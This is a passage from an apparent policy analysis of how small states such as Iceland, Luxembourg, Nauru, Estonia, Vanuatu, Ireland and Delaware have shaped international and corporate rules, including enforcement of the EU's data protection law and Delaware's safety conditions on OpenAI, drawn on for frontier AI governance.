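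HavenCo's founders promised to accept almost any material except child pornography, spam and attacks on other computers. They wanted to protect free speech and privacy, while the Bates family wanted income. The company attracted few customers, and Britain hardly had to respond. Ryan Lackey, its most active founder, fell out with the company in 2002, and its website disappeared in 2008.

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann studied HavenCo's failure in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012). Some of the causes were ordinary business problems, such as a shortage of money and a poor internet connection that ran through other countries. Most customers also had little use for a server outside the law, because their owners, users and bank accounts were still subject to it. A government that wanted to stop a website could arrest the person who ran it.

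Grimmelmann's more original argument is that HavenCo needed law even though it wanted to escape it. Sealand could offer the company freedom from other people's rules, but it had no independent court to make the Bates family keep the promises on which the business depended. The family eventually took control of HavenCo. It also rejected Lackey's plan for a video service that would have infringed copyright, because it did not want to provoke Britain. Grimmelmann's argument is consistent with Dharmapala and Hines's finding that tax havens tend to be well governed.

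Iceland had real courts and gave firms better reason to trust it. In June 2010 its parliament passed a resolution, with no votes against, asking the government to make the country a haven for journalists and publishers. The 2008 banking collapse had made secrecy unpopular, and in 2009 a failed bank had obtained an injunction to stop the national broadcaster from reporting on its leaked loan records. Campaigners, including some from WikiLeaks, proposed combining the strongest protections from several countries, covering journalists' sources, whistleblowers, internet hosts, access to government documents and foreign libel judgments.

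The resolution changed no law by itself, and parliament enacted only parts of the programme. In 2011 it passed a media law that protected sources, followed by a new access-to-information law in 2012 and a whistleblower law in 2020. Protection from foreign libel judgments, which might have done most to attract publishers, never became law. It would probably have caused a conflict like Malta's, because a treaty between Iceland and the EU generally requires each side to enforce the other's civil judgments.

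No major publisher moved to Iceland because of the plan. Data centres did come, but mainly for cheap electricity and a cool climate. The plan also could not protect data held abroad. American prosecutors sought the Twitter records of Birgitta Jónsdóttir, the member of parliament who had led the campaign, and in 2011 an American court ordered Twitter to hand them over because the company and its records were in the United States.

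HavenCo was irrelevant by the criteria used here. Iceland's plan was also irrelevant as a haven, but as domestic reform it gave Icelandic journalists new protections. There is no good evidence that another country copied the package, and its individual laws resembled existing laws elsewhere.

### Genetic databases in Iceland and Estonia

Iceland had tried an even more ambitious law in 1998. The Health Sector Database Act allowed the government to license one company to combine the whole population's medical records and link them to family trees and genetic data. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, detailed genealogies and good medical records, so researchers hoped to trace inherited diseases more easily there. The government wanted investment and skilled jobs. In 2000 it gave the licence to deCODE genetics, a local company whose plans had helped inspire the law.

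The act presumed consent unless people opted out, and about 20,000 did. Supporters argued that encryption would protect privacy and that asking everyone individually would leave gaps in the data. The Icelandic Medical Association answered that patients had given the information to their doctors for treatment, not to a company for research. Critics also disliked giving one firm exclusive commercial rights for up to twelve years.

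A student, Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, asked the authorities to keep her dead father's records out of the database. In November 2003 the Supreme Court ruled in her favour. It held that she had her own privacy interest, because her father's hereditary traits could reveal something about her. It also found that the act did not define the safeguards for anonymity clearly enough to satisfy the constitution. Removing names would not protect patients much if someone could recognise them from their age, town, occupation and medical history.

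Nobody ever built the database. DeCODE instead recruited volunteers and obtained their consent, which supporters of the act had regarded as an obstacle. More than half of Iceland's adults eventually took part. The company made many important discoveries about inherited disease, went bankrupt in 2009, and became part of the American drug company Amgen in 2012.

Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, chose a different model in its Human Genes Research Act of December 2000. Donors had to give written consent, could later demand that data identifying them be destroyed, and had a right not to know their results. The act also banned employers and insurers from using genetic data to discriminate. The project's private investor stopped funding it in 2004, after only about 10,000 people had joined. The state then paid for it, and more than 200,000 people, about a fifth of the country's adults, have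 now given samples.

Iceland's law doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. It didn't attract a group of foreign firms, and no other country adopted presumed consent for a commercial database of this kind. But it affected rules elsewhere as an example to avoid. The Icelandic Medical Association took its objections to the World Medical Association, the international body for doctors, which issued a declaration on health databases in 2002 and a broader one in 2016. Both normally require patients' consent.

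It is uncertain how much of this was due to Iceland. Doctors had accepted informed consent as a principle of medical research for decades, so Estonia and the World Medical Association would probably have relied on it anyway. The controversy may mainly have made doctors and legislators decide earlier how the principle applied to databases. Estonia is not clearly a trendsetter either, because its main provision came from research ethics that other countries already shared.

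### Luxembourg's law on space mining

Luxembourg is a better example of an unusual legal idea that spread. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but it doesn't say clearly whether a company can own material it extracts there. In November 2015 the United States passed a law giving American citizens and companies the right to own and sell such material. In July 2017 Luxembourg became the first European country to pass a law stating that people can own space resources.

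Luxembourg's government wanted an industry that would reduce its dependence on finance, and had already helped to found the satellite operator SES in the 1980s. The law required companies to have a legal seat in Luxembourg and ministerial authorisation for each mission, but allowed foreign owners. It also required sound governance, suitable shareholders and an independent audit, conditions familiar from Luxembourg's financial law. Companies therefore had a more complete licensing procedure than under the American act, which had recognised ownership without creating a permit for mining.

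Luxembourg attracted firms with money as well as with its law. The government said it would make €200 million available for the sector, and it invested €12 million in Planetary Resources, an American company that planned to mine asteroids. The company ran short of funds, and Luxembourg lost its investment when a blockchain firm bought the company's assets in 2018. Ispace, a Japanese company, opened a European office in Luxembourg and built a small lunar rover there, which was lost in June 2025 when the company's lander crashed on the Moon.

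Large states made little effort to stop Luxembourg, although Russia criticised national laws of this kind. The United Arab Emirates passed a general space law that covers resources in 2019, and Japan passed a law specifically on space resources in 2021. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan were among the first to sign the Artemis Accords in 2020, American-led principles under which extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory.

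Luxembourg probably contributed to this spread, but the evidence that it set the trend is weak. The American law came first and had the same central idea. The UAE had a cooperation agreement with Luxembourg from 2017, so its officials very likely knew the Luxembourg law. But the UAE and Japan also had close space partnerships with the United States. Their use of permits is poor evidence of copying, because the Outer Space Treaty requires every state to authorise and supervise its companies' activities in space.

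Luxembourg more plausibly made the American position easier for others to adopt. When only the United States recognised private ownership, critics could call it an attempt by one power to rewrite the treaty for its own companies. That criticism became harder to sustain once a small European state with a different legal tradition took the same position. A small jurisdiction could similarly make a frontier AI rule easier for others to adopt by adopting it soon after a large jurisdiction does.

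Luxembourg's conditions are at least as detailed as the American ones, so on present evidence it is not a regulatory haven. No company has yet mined anything commercially in space under any of these laws. That probably helped the laws spread, because governments could recognise a right to space resources without imposing costs on an existing industry. A rule requiring frontier developers to delay a release would impose such costs immediately.

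## Diplomatic campaigns by small states

Luxembourg backed its legal idea with €200 million. Small states that campaign at the UN rarely have that much money or a market that firms need, so their campaigns show how far persuasion can go without either. A campaign can change texts, such as treaties, UN resolutions and court opinions, or it can change how the states that own a technology use it. Changes to texts are much easier to document, but conduct sometimes stays the same after a text changes. Campaigners often reply that the stigma a text creates takes years to change what governments do. Governments have given up practices this way before, so the age of a campaign matters when judging its results.

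### Malta's proposal for the deep seabed

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, spoke about the ocean floor for most of a day's debate. Malta had been independent for three years and had about 320,000 people. Pardo warned that the most advanced countries would soon divide up the deep seabed for military use and for mining nodules, lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. He proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the "common heritage of mankind", which no state could own. An international agency would manage it and share the profits, mainly with poor countries.

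In 1970 the General Assembly adopted Pardo's principle in a declaration by 108 votes to none, with the United States in favour. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 made it binding on members and created the International Seabed Authority to license exploration and mining. President Johnson had already said in 1966 that the ocean floor should remain the legacy of all human beings, so Pardo was not the only source of the idea. The naval powers would probably have wanted a new convention anyway, to settle how far territorial waters extend. But Malta put the seabed on the UN's agenda, and without Pardo the principle would probably have had a smaller place in the treaty.

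Pardo had a mixed effect on how states behaved. The United States never joined the convention, at first because it objected to limits on production and to rules that would have forced companies to share their technology. It had already passed its own seabed mining law in 1980. Most other industrial countries stayed out until a 1994 agreement removed the provisions they disliked. Since then, China, Russia, Japan, Germany and France have all obtained exploration contracts from the authority instead of making their own claims. This changed how states with the technology behave, although they have given up little, because nobody has yet shown that mining the deep seabed is profitable. Coastal states also gave themselves exclusive rights to resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores, which removed much of the wealth that Pardo had hoped to share.

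### Nauru and the two-year rule

A company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a sponsor that is a member state of the International Seabed Authority. Nauru, a Pacific microstate of about 12,000 people, sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Nauru worried that an accident could leave it liable for damages it could never pay, so in 2010 it proposed that the authority ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to clarify a sponsor's obligations and liability.

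The tribunal's seabed chamber answered in February 2011 that a sponsor must do what it reasonably can to prevent its company from causing harm, but does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs. The sponsor needs its own laws and supervision, since a contract with the company is not enough. It must also take a precautionary approach and make sure that the company assesses the environmental effects. The sponsor is liable only if it neglects these duties and the neglect causes damage. Otherwise it owes nothing, even if the company cannot pay.

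In its 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber refused to set a lower standard for poor countries that sponsor seabed mining. It warned that companies might otherwise look for "sponsoring States of convenience", much as shipowners register ships in countries with lenient rules. Nauru passed a seabed minerals law in 2015, so the opinion probably influenced at least its legislation. It is unclear whether such a small government can supervise a company mining four kilometres under the sea, and this has not been tested on a commercial mine.

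In June 2021 Nauru used a clause in the 1994 agreement on seabed mining to press the International Seabed Authority to finish its mining rules. Once a state gives notice that a company it sponsors intends to apply for a mining contract, the authority's council has two years to complete the rules. If it misses the deadline, it must still consider the application, and lawyers disagree about whether it could turn the company down. The council held extra meetings but missed the July 2023 deadline, then missed its new target of 2025. Meanwhile, Palau, Fiji and Samoa started an alliance for a moratorium on seabed mining in 2022, and by mid-2025 nearly 40 governments supported a moratorium or a pause. Nauru, one of the world's smallest states, had set the timetable of an organisation with about 170 members, but it did not get the rules it wanted and probably helped its opponents to organise.

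In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law, and The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days, without waiting for the authority. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), conservation groups sued in September over the government's certification of the exploration application, the first under that law since Trump took office. They object that officials released no environmental studies for public review. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision on both exploration and commercial mining by mid-December. Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) reports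 that in November the United States also awarded its first leases to explore the seabed in its own waters, after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres.

The undercutting model predicts that havens will be small, but in this case a company left a microstate's sponsorship route for a faster one in the world's largest economy. A small state that hosted an AI developer could lose it in the same way.

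Supporters of Pardo's principle can argue that it has spread far enough to make American permits less valuable. If other countries refuse to buy or process metal mined under those permits, the principle will have restrained the United States even though the United States never accepted it. Supporters can hardly argue that the principle needs more time to become known, since it is nearly sixty years old.

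### Estonia and the rules of cyber conflict

In April 2007 Estonia, with about 1.3 million people, moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of its capital, Tallinn. For about three weeks attackers flooded the websites of its government, banks and newspapers with traffic. Estonia blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Estonia had proposed a NATO cyber defence centre in 2004, and the attacks made the case for it much easier to argue. The centre opened in Tallinn in 2008.

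The centre's best-known product is the *Tallinn Manual*, a group of experts' account of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The first edition, from 2013, covered attacks serious enough to count as warfare. The second, from 2017, added the far more common operations below that level, as Vaba Eesti Sõna's *Atlantic Council launch of Tallinn Manual 2.0* explains. Neither edition binds any state. An essay from TalTech, a university in Tallinn, suggests that the manual may be the best-known artefact of Estonian foreign policy. Estonia was mostly the host, since the experts came from many countries and an American law professor, Michael Schmitt, directed the work.

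Estonia also had a seat in the UN expert group that agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states behave in cyberspace in 2015. One is that a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. *Let Them Roar* (Adamson and Homburger, 2019) uses Estonia and the Netherlands as case studies of how small states became norm entrepreneurs in this field. But Russia had been raising the subject at the UN since 1998, and the United States, Russia and China all had experts in the group. The group would probably have produced similar norms without Estonia.

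Crandall and Allan (2015) found in *Small States and Big Ideas* that NATO membership helped Estonia's campaign, although it also had limits. Earlier research had looked mainly at neutral states, which can present themselves as impartial. Membership gave Estonia a platform and a ready audience. One likely limit is that Russia and China have little reason to trust rules that come from a NATO centre.

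Later evidence fits this. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* describes an analysis in which the Tallinn centre found that most NATO members have now stated how they think international law applies to cyber operations. The core rules have not changed in decades. Estonia and its centre may therefore have helped allies express a shared view, but those allies were not the states Estonia most wanted to restrain.

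Russia's conduct did not improve after its expert accepted the norm on critical infrastructure. Five months later, in December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. *How can small states deter cyberattacks*, a thesis on Estonia and Singapore, suggests a more lenient test, which is whether adversaries refrain from large, destructive attacks on the small state itself. Estonia might pass that test, but its NATO membership could explain the restraint as well as any norm could. In August 2022, after Estonia removed another Soviet monument, it suffered its heaviest cyberattacks since 2007. Few people noticed because its defences had improved so much, not because the attackers had learned to respect the norm.

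The campaign did bring Estonia benefits of another kind. Rõigas (2015), in *A Small State Utilising its Niche Capability for Influence*, interviewed eight Estonian officials and two officials who had represented a large state in Estonia. The interviewees thought expertise in cyber security had improved the country's image, made it a more valued partner and so helped strengthen its allies' security guarantees. Officials have reasons to think well of their own policy, but the claim is plausible.

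### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Ireland led one of the most successful campaigns by a small state to control a weapon. In 1958, when the country had fewer than three million people, its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed that the UN act to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution unanimously in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain joined from the start because the treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons while other members gave up the right to build any.

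Nuclear powers that joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would have to give up weapons they want to keep. In 2013, Norway hosted the first of three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Costa Rica, together with larger states such as Mexico and South Africa, then pressed for a ban. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, which prohibits its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021. Norway has stayed out because it belongs to NATO and relies on American nuclear protection.

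The campaign has done very well at producing texts. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN report, counts 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty and 26 further signatories, together more than half of the world's states. The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Their declaration condemned the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

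None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), and neither have the 33 states that rely on a nuclear ally. In Europe, only Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See are parties, and Liechtenstein has signed, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). All six have fewer than ten million people. The number of warheads available for use rose from 9,272 in 2017, when the treaty was adopted, to 9,745 by the start of 2026, according to the same organisation's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

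The rise doesn't prove that the ban had no effect, since Russia's war in Ukraine and China's growing power might have pushed the number even higher without it. But the treaty long ago passed the one-third share at which norms have sometimes tipped, and there is no sign of a cascade among the states that matter most. The theory of norms predicts this outcome when the powers a norm depends on stay out.

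Opponents argue that the treaty deepens divisions between states and could undermine the NPT, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Supporters, including Sanders-Zakre and Shelden (2026) of the campaign group ICAN in *One Year In*, answer that it strengthens the norm against nuclear weapons whatever the nuclear powers do for now. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor argues for patience. The ban has fewer members than the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention had at the same age, but since the pandemic it has grown at much the same pace as they did, and both took years to acquire their present authority.

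The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain belonged to both older treaties from the day each came into force. Many other states have joined the ban, but none of the major powers has. Even membership did not ensure compliance, since the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention.

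### Autonomous weapons and the November 2026 conference

Austria, Ireland and New Zealand have also worked for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. Talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Unlike the negotiations on the nuclear ban, these talks include the main military powers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

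Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama joined three larger states, Belgium, Brazil and Mexico, in proposing to open treaty negotiations. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026) describes how the text then weakened in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

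| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
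| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of this account rests on what delegates said about a closed meeting. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but admitted that people could also take a more negative view.

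The small states therefore failed to get even the text they wanted. Supporters of the nuclear ban left a forum that required consensus, negotiated under majority rule, and produced a strong treaty that the nuclear powers ignore. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could now do the same, as other states did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A small state that wants limits on frontier AI would probably have to choose between a weak text that the United States and China accept and a strong one that they do not.

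Waiting is harder to justify for autonomous weapons than for nuclear ones. Activists cited by ABC News say armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike on their own, though not yet widely. States can usually agree on a ban more easily before armies depend on a weapon, so each extra year of talks may make stigma less effective.

### Vanuatu and the World Court

Vanuatu, a Pacific microstate of about 330,000 people, avoided the veto by going to the International Court of Justice. In 2019, law students in the Pacific proposed asking the court what international law requires of states on climate change (Northeastern University School of Law, *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026). Vanuatu's government took up the campaign, and in March 2023 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to put the question to the court.

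The choice of an advisory opinion mattered because the General Assembly can request one by majority vote, without any defendant's consent. The court can hear a lawsuit between states only if the defendant accepts its jurisdiction, so when the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014 for failing to pursue disarmament, only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead. The judges dismissed those in 2016 because they found that the parties had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands sued.

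The International Court of Justice gave its unanimous opinion on climate change in July 2025. It held that states have a duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions and may be legally responsible if they fail, as IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) summarises. The duty includes regulating private companies. The opinion is not binding, but it gives judges and negotiators an authoritative reading of the law, which a General Assembly resolution cannot provide.

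Vanuatu then sought a resolution to put the opinion into practice. Twelve other states sponsored it, including Singapore, Barbados and the Netherlands (Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office, *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026). The General Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia, the three largest oil producers, voted against it. *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (Jordan Times, 2026) reports that pressure from major emitters had already weakened the text. The final version urges states to move away from fossil fuels and asks the UN secretary-general for a report on ways to improve compliance (Inside Climate News, *U.N. General Assembly Embraces Court Opinion*).

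There is little evidence so far that the opinion has reduced anyone's emissions. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in January 2026, although Trump had decided to leave before the court ruled. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reports that the opinion has begun to influence climate lawsuits. Such lawsuits are its most promising route to changing conduct, because national courts can order their governments to act, and governments usually obey their own courts more readily than a UN resolution. They will work best in countries that have independent courts and climate laws, but those countries are not always the largest emitters.

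The argument for patience is strongest here, since the court's opinion on climate change is less than eighteen months old. A small state could ask the court a similar question about AI, such as whether the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries obliges a government to supervise its frontier developers. The answer would be less certain than it was for climate change, where the judges could draw on several treaties and decades of agreed science.

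### How long stigma takes

| Campaign | Start | Main text so far | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep seabed | Pardo's speech, 1967 | Convention in force, 1994 | 27 |
| Cyber conflict | Attacks on Estonia, 2007 | Voluntary UN norms, 2015 | 8 |
| Nuclear ban | Oslo conference, 2013 | Treaty in force, 2021 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons | First UN talks, 2014 | No agreed rules by late 2026 | More than 12 |
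| Climate opinion | Students' campaign, 2019 | World Court opinion, 2025 | 6 |

These times cover only how long it took to produce a text, and any effect of stigma on the most powerful states comes later. The usual evidence for such an effect comes from the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined the ban, but it hardly used these mines after the 1991 Gulf War, and for years American governments felt obliged to explain why they kept them.

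The landmine stigma later weakened when governments felt threatened. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice they were leaving the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Four of the five are small states, the group that is supposed to gain most from international rules. If stigma can fade that quickly for a weapon of modest military value, it will probably be a weak restraint on AI models that governments regard as decisive.

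Taken alone, the appeal to patience is also impossible to refute, because a campaigner can always ask for another ten years. It becomes testable if the campaigner names earlier signs to look for, such as banks ending their financing of the producers or allies refusing to host the weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor finds that a growing number of allies are taking part in nuclear strike exercises, which is a discouraging sign for the nuclear ban. For frontier AI, comparable signs would be a large customer refusing to buy an untested model or a developer citing the norm as its reason for delaying a release. These signs would need to appear within a year or two, because developers replace their models quickly.

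## Ireland, Luxembourg and Delaware as legal seats of large firms

The authorities where a company has its legal seat can act on it directly, whereas persuading other governments can take small states years. Ireland (about 5.4 million people) and Luxembourg (under 700,000) have used this power over several of the largest technology companies since 2018, and their record includes both fines and delays. Delaware used it in 2025 to obtain safety conditions from OpenAI, and is the only small jurisdiction known to have obtained such conditions from a frontier developer.

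### The lead-authority rule in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. When a company handles personal data in several member states, the authority in the country of its main establishment leads any case about that handling. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, unless the company decides how to use the data somewhere else in the EU. Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X chose Dublin, and Amazon chose Luxembourg.

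The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where each country has one vote. The board can bind the lead authority, normally by a two-thirds majority. A small host country can therefore be overruled, but it still controls the pace because the others cannot vote until its authority has written a draft.

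A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national regulator can act against it. In March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In February 2024, OpenAI made its Dublin subsidiary responsible for European users' data, and Ireland's regulator became its lead authority. A seat in a small country gives a company one main regulator instead of about thirty, which is useful even if that regulator is strict.

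### The main Irish and Luxembourg decisions

| Company and subject | Complaint or inquiry began | Decision | Years | Fine | Role of other regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, data breach | January 2019 | December 2020 | 1.9 | €450,000 | Board required a higher fine |
| Amazon, advertising (Luxembourg) | May 2018 | July 2021 | 3.1 | €746 million | No vote by the board |
| WhatsApp, information for users | December 2018 | September 2021 | 2.7 | €225 million | Board required a higher fine |
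| Facebook and Instagram, advertising | May 2018 | January 2023 | 4.6 | €390 million | Board overturned Ireland's legal reasoning |
| Facebook, transfers to the United States | August 2020 | May 2023 | 2.7 | €1.2 billion | Board required a fine |
| LinkedIn, advertising | May 2018 | October 2024 | 6.4 | €310 million | No objections |
| TikTok, transfers to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | 3.6 | €530 million | No objections |

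In the WhatsApp case, Ireland's Data Protection Commission proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million for failing to tell people clearly how the company used their data. Eight other authorities objected. The European Data Protection Board found further violations, told the Irish commission to take the turnover of WhatsApp's parent company into account, and cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. The Irish commission then set the fine at €225 million. In response, WhatsApp rewrote its privacy policy, but only for European users.

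Ireland's data protection regulator had accepted Meta's argument that its contract with Facebook and Instagram users allowed it to show them personalised advertising. The European Data Protection Board rejected this, and the fine for Facebook alone rose from a proposed maximum of €36 million to €210 million. The board also told the regulator to open a wider investigation of Meta. The regulator sued the board over that instruction and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025.

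Norway then took the case further. It has about 5.5 million people, applies the GDPR without being an EU member, and hosted no important part of Meta. In July 2023 it used an emergency procedure to ban Meta's behavioural advertising to Norwegians for three months, and it fined the company one million kroner a day for ignoring the ban. In October the European Data Protection Board, a group of regulators that includes Norway's and can overrule Ireland's, extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area and gave Ireland two weeks to impose it. Meta began asking Europeans either to consent to behavioural advertising or to pay for a version without it.

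By the end of 2025, Ireland had imposed more than €4 billion in GDPR fines, over half the total for all European authorities. The final fines in the WhatsApp, Facebook advertising and Facebook transfer cases exceeded the most that Ireland had proposed by a total of more than €1.5 billion, so other regulators were responsible for over a third of the Irish total. They raised no objections in the later LinkedIn and TikTok cases, perhaps because Ireland had learned what the board would accept.

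### Critics' figures on delay and Ireland's defence

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that Ireland had left 98% of its major European cases unresolved. In 2023 it reported that the European Data Protection Board had overruled three quarters of Ireland's decisions in such cases. In May 2021 the European Parliament asked the Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR, but the Commission took none.

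The Irish regulator replied that the first figure left out most of its work. By its own count, it had concluded about two thirds of its cross-border complaints by the end of 2021, settling many without a formal decision. It also argued that a hasty decision against a company with unlimited legal resources would not survive an appeal. The regulator's small budget was part of the problem at first, but the government raised it from under €2 million in 2014 to about €28 million in 2024.

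Two cases suggest that size and caution don't fully explain the delay. In May 2018 the French group La Quadrature du Net filed similar complaints about targeted advertising against Amazon and LinkedIn. Luxembourg, with an eighth of Ireland's population, decided the Amazon case in a little over three years, while Ireland took more than six years to decide the LinkedIn case. But Luxembourg's law on professional secrecy kept the regulator from publishing its decision while Amazon could still appeal, so the public learned of the fine from Amazon's report to investors.

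Companies don't have to pay fines from Ireland's privacy regulator while they appeal, and by 2025 less than 1% of the fines had been collected. The regulator's informal requests and court applications worked much faster. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard by about a month in 2023 after the regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. In August 2024 the regulator asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from training its Grok model on Europeans' posts, and X agreed within days to suspend it. Both interventions affected frontier developers, but they concerned privacy, and Google kept offering Bard elsewhere in the meantime.

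Whether Ireland is a regulatory haven is debatable. The firms came largely for low corporate tax, an English-speaking workforce and access to the EU market, and the written rules were the same as in France or Germany. But slow enforcement can attract or keep firms just as loose rules can, as Malta's crypto licences also suggested.

### Why the AI Act gave enforcement to the Commission

If the AI Act had copied the GDPR's enforcement system, Ireland would probably have become the main European regulator of frontier AI, since several leading developers have their European headquarters in Dublin. Legislators instead gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The reason given in the Act's preamble is expertise, since one central office can use scarce specialists better than 27 national authorities competing to hire them.

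Dissatisfaction with Ireland was very likely another reason the AI Act gave enforcement powers to the Commission, although the preamble doesn't mention it. The precedent was the Digital Services Act of 2022, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's first draft left most enforcement to the country where a platform was established. France and other governments, pointing to delays under the GDPR, pressed for a stronger central role, and the final law put the Commission in charge of enforcing the largest platforms' main duties. The AI Act took the same approach two years later.

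For data protection, the EU has kept the lead-authority rule and added deadlines. A regulation adopted in 2025 and applying from 2027 requires most cross-border investigations to end within 15 months. A small member state that hosts an AI developer can therefore still act on privacy, but the EU has removed the state's power over the safety duties in the AI Act. The Commission can also come under pressure, as when President Trump threatened tariffs in 2025 over European digital rules, but a company can't leave the Commission's jurisdiction without giving up the EU market.

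### Delaware's conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. In late 2024 it planned to turn that arm into an ordinary public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit would have become a separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety.

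Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review of OpenAI's recapitalization on 9 October 2024. Her power came from charity law, under which Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case this means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She could not license AI models, but she could have gone to court to block a transaction that harmed the nonprofit, and investors would probably not have ignored that risk. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms.

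In May 2025, after discussions with Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" on 28 October, which Fortune (2025) called a critical regulatory hurdle. The conditions that bear on safety were:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
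- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend all of the company's board meetings.
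- Within a year, at least one other director would also sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The power to stop a release goes further than the American state laws on frontier AI, but it belongs to a committee of OpenAI's own directors, not to Delaware. The committee's remit also covers development, including internal testing, which some lawyers think the EU's AI Act leaves out.

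The review's clearest effect is that the nonprofit kept control, since OpenAI had publicly planned to end that control. Some of the other conditions preserved existing arrangements. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), a parallel agreement signed by OpenAI, traces the safety committee's authority to a September 2024 board decision and describes the committee's right of approval as "consistent with current practice".

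### California's part in the agreement

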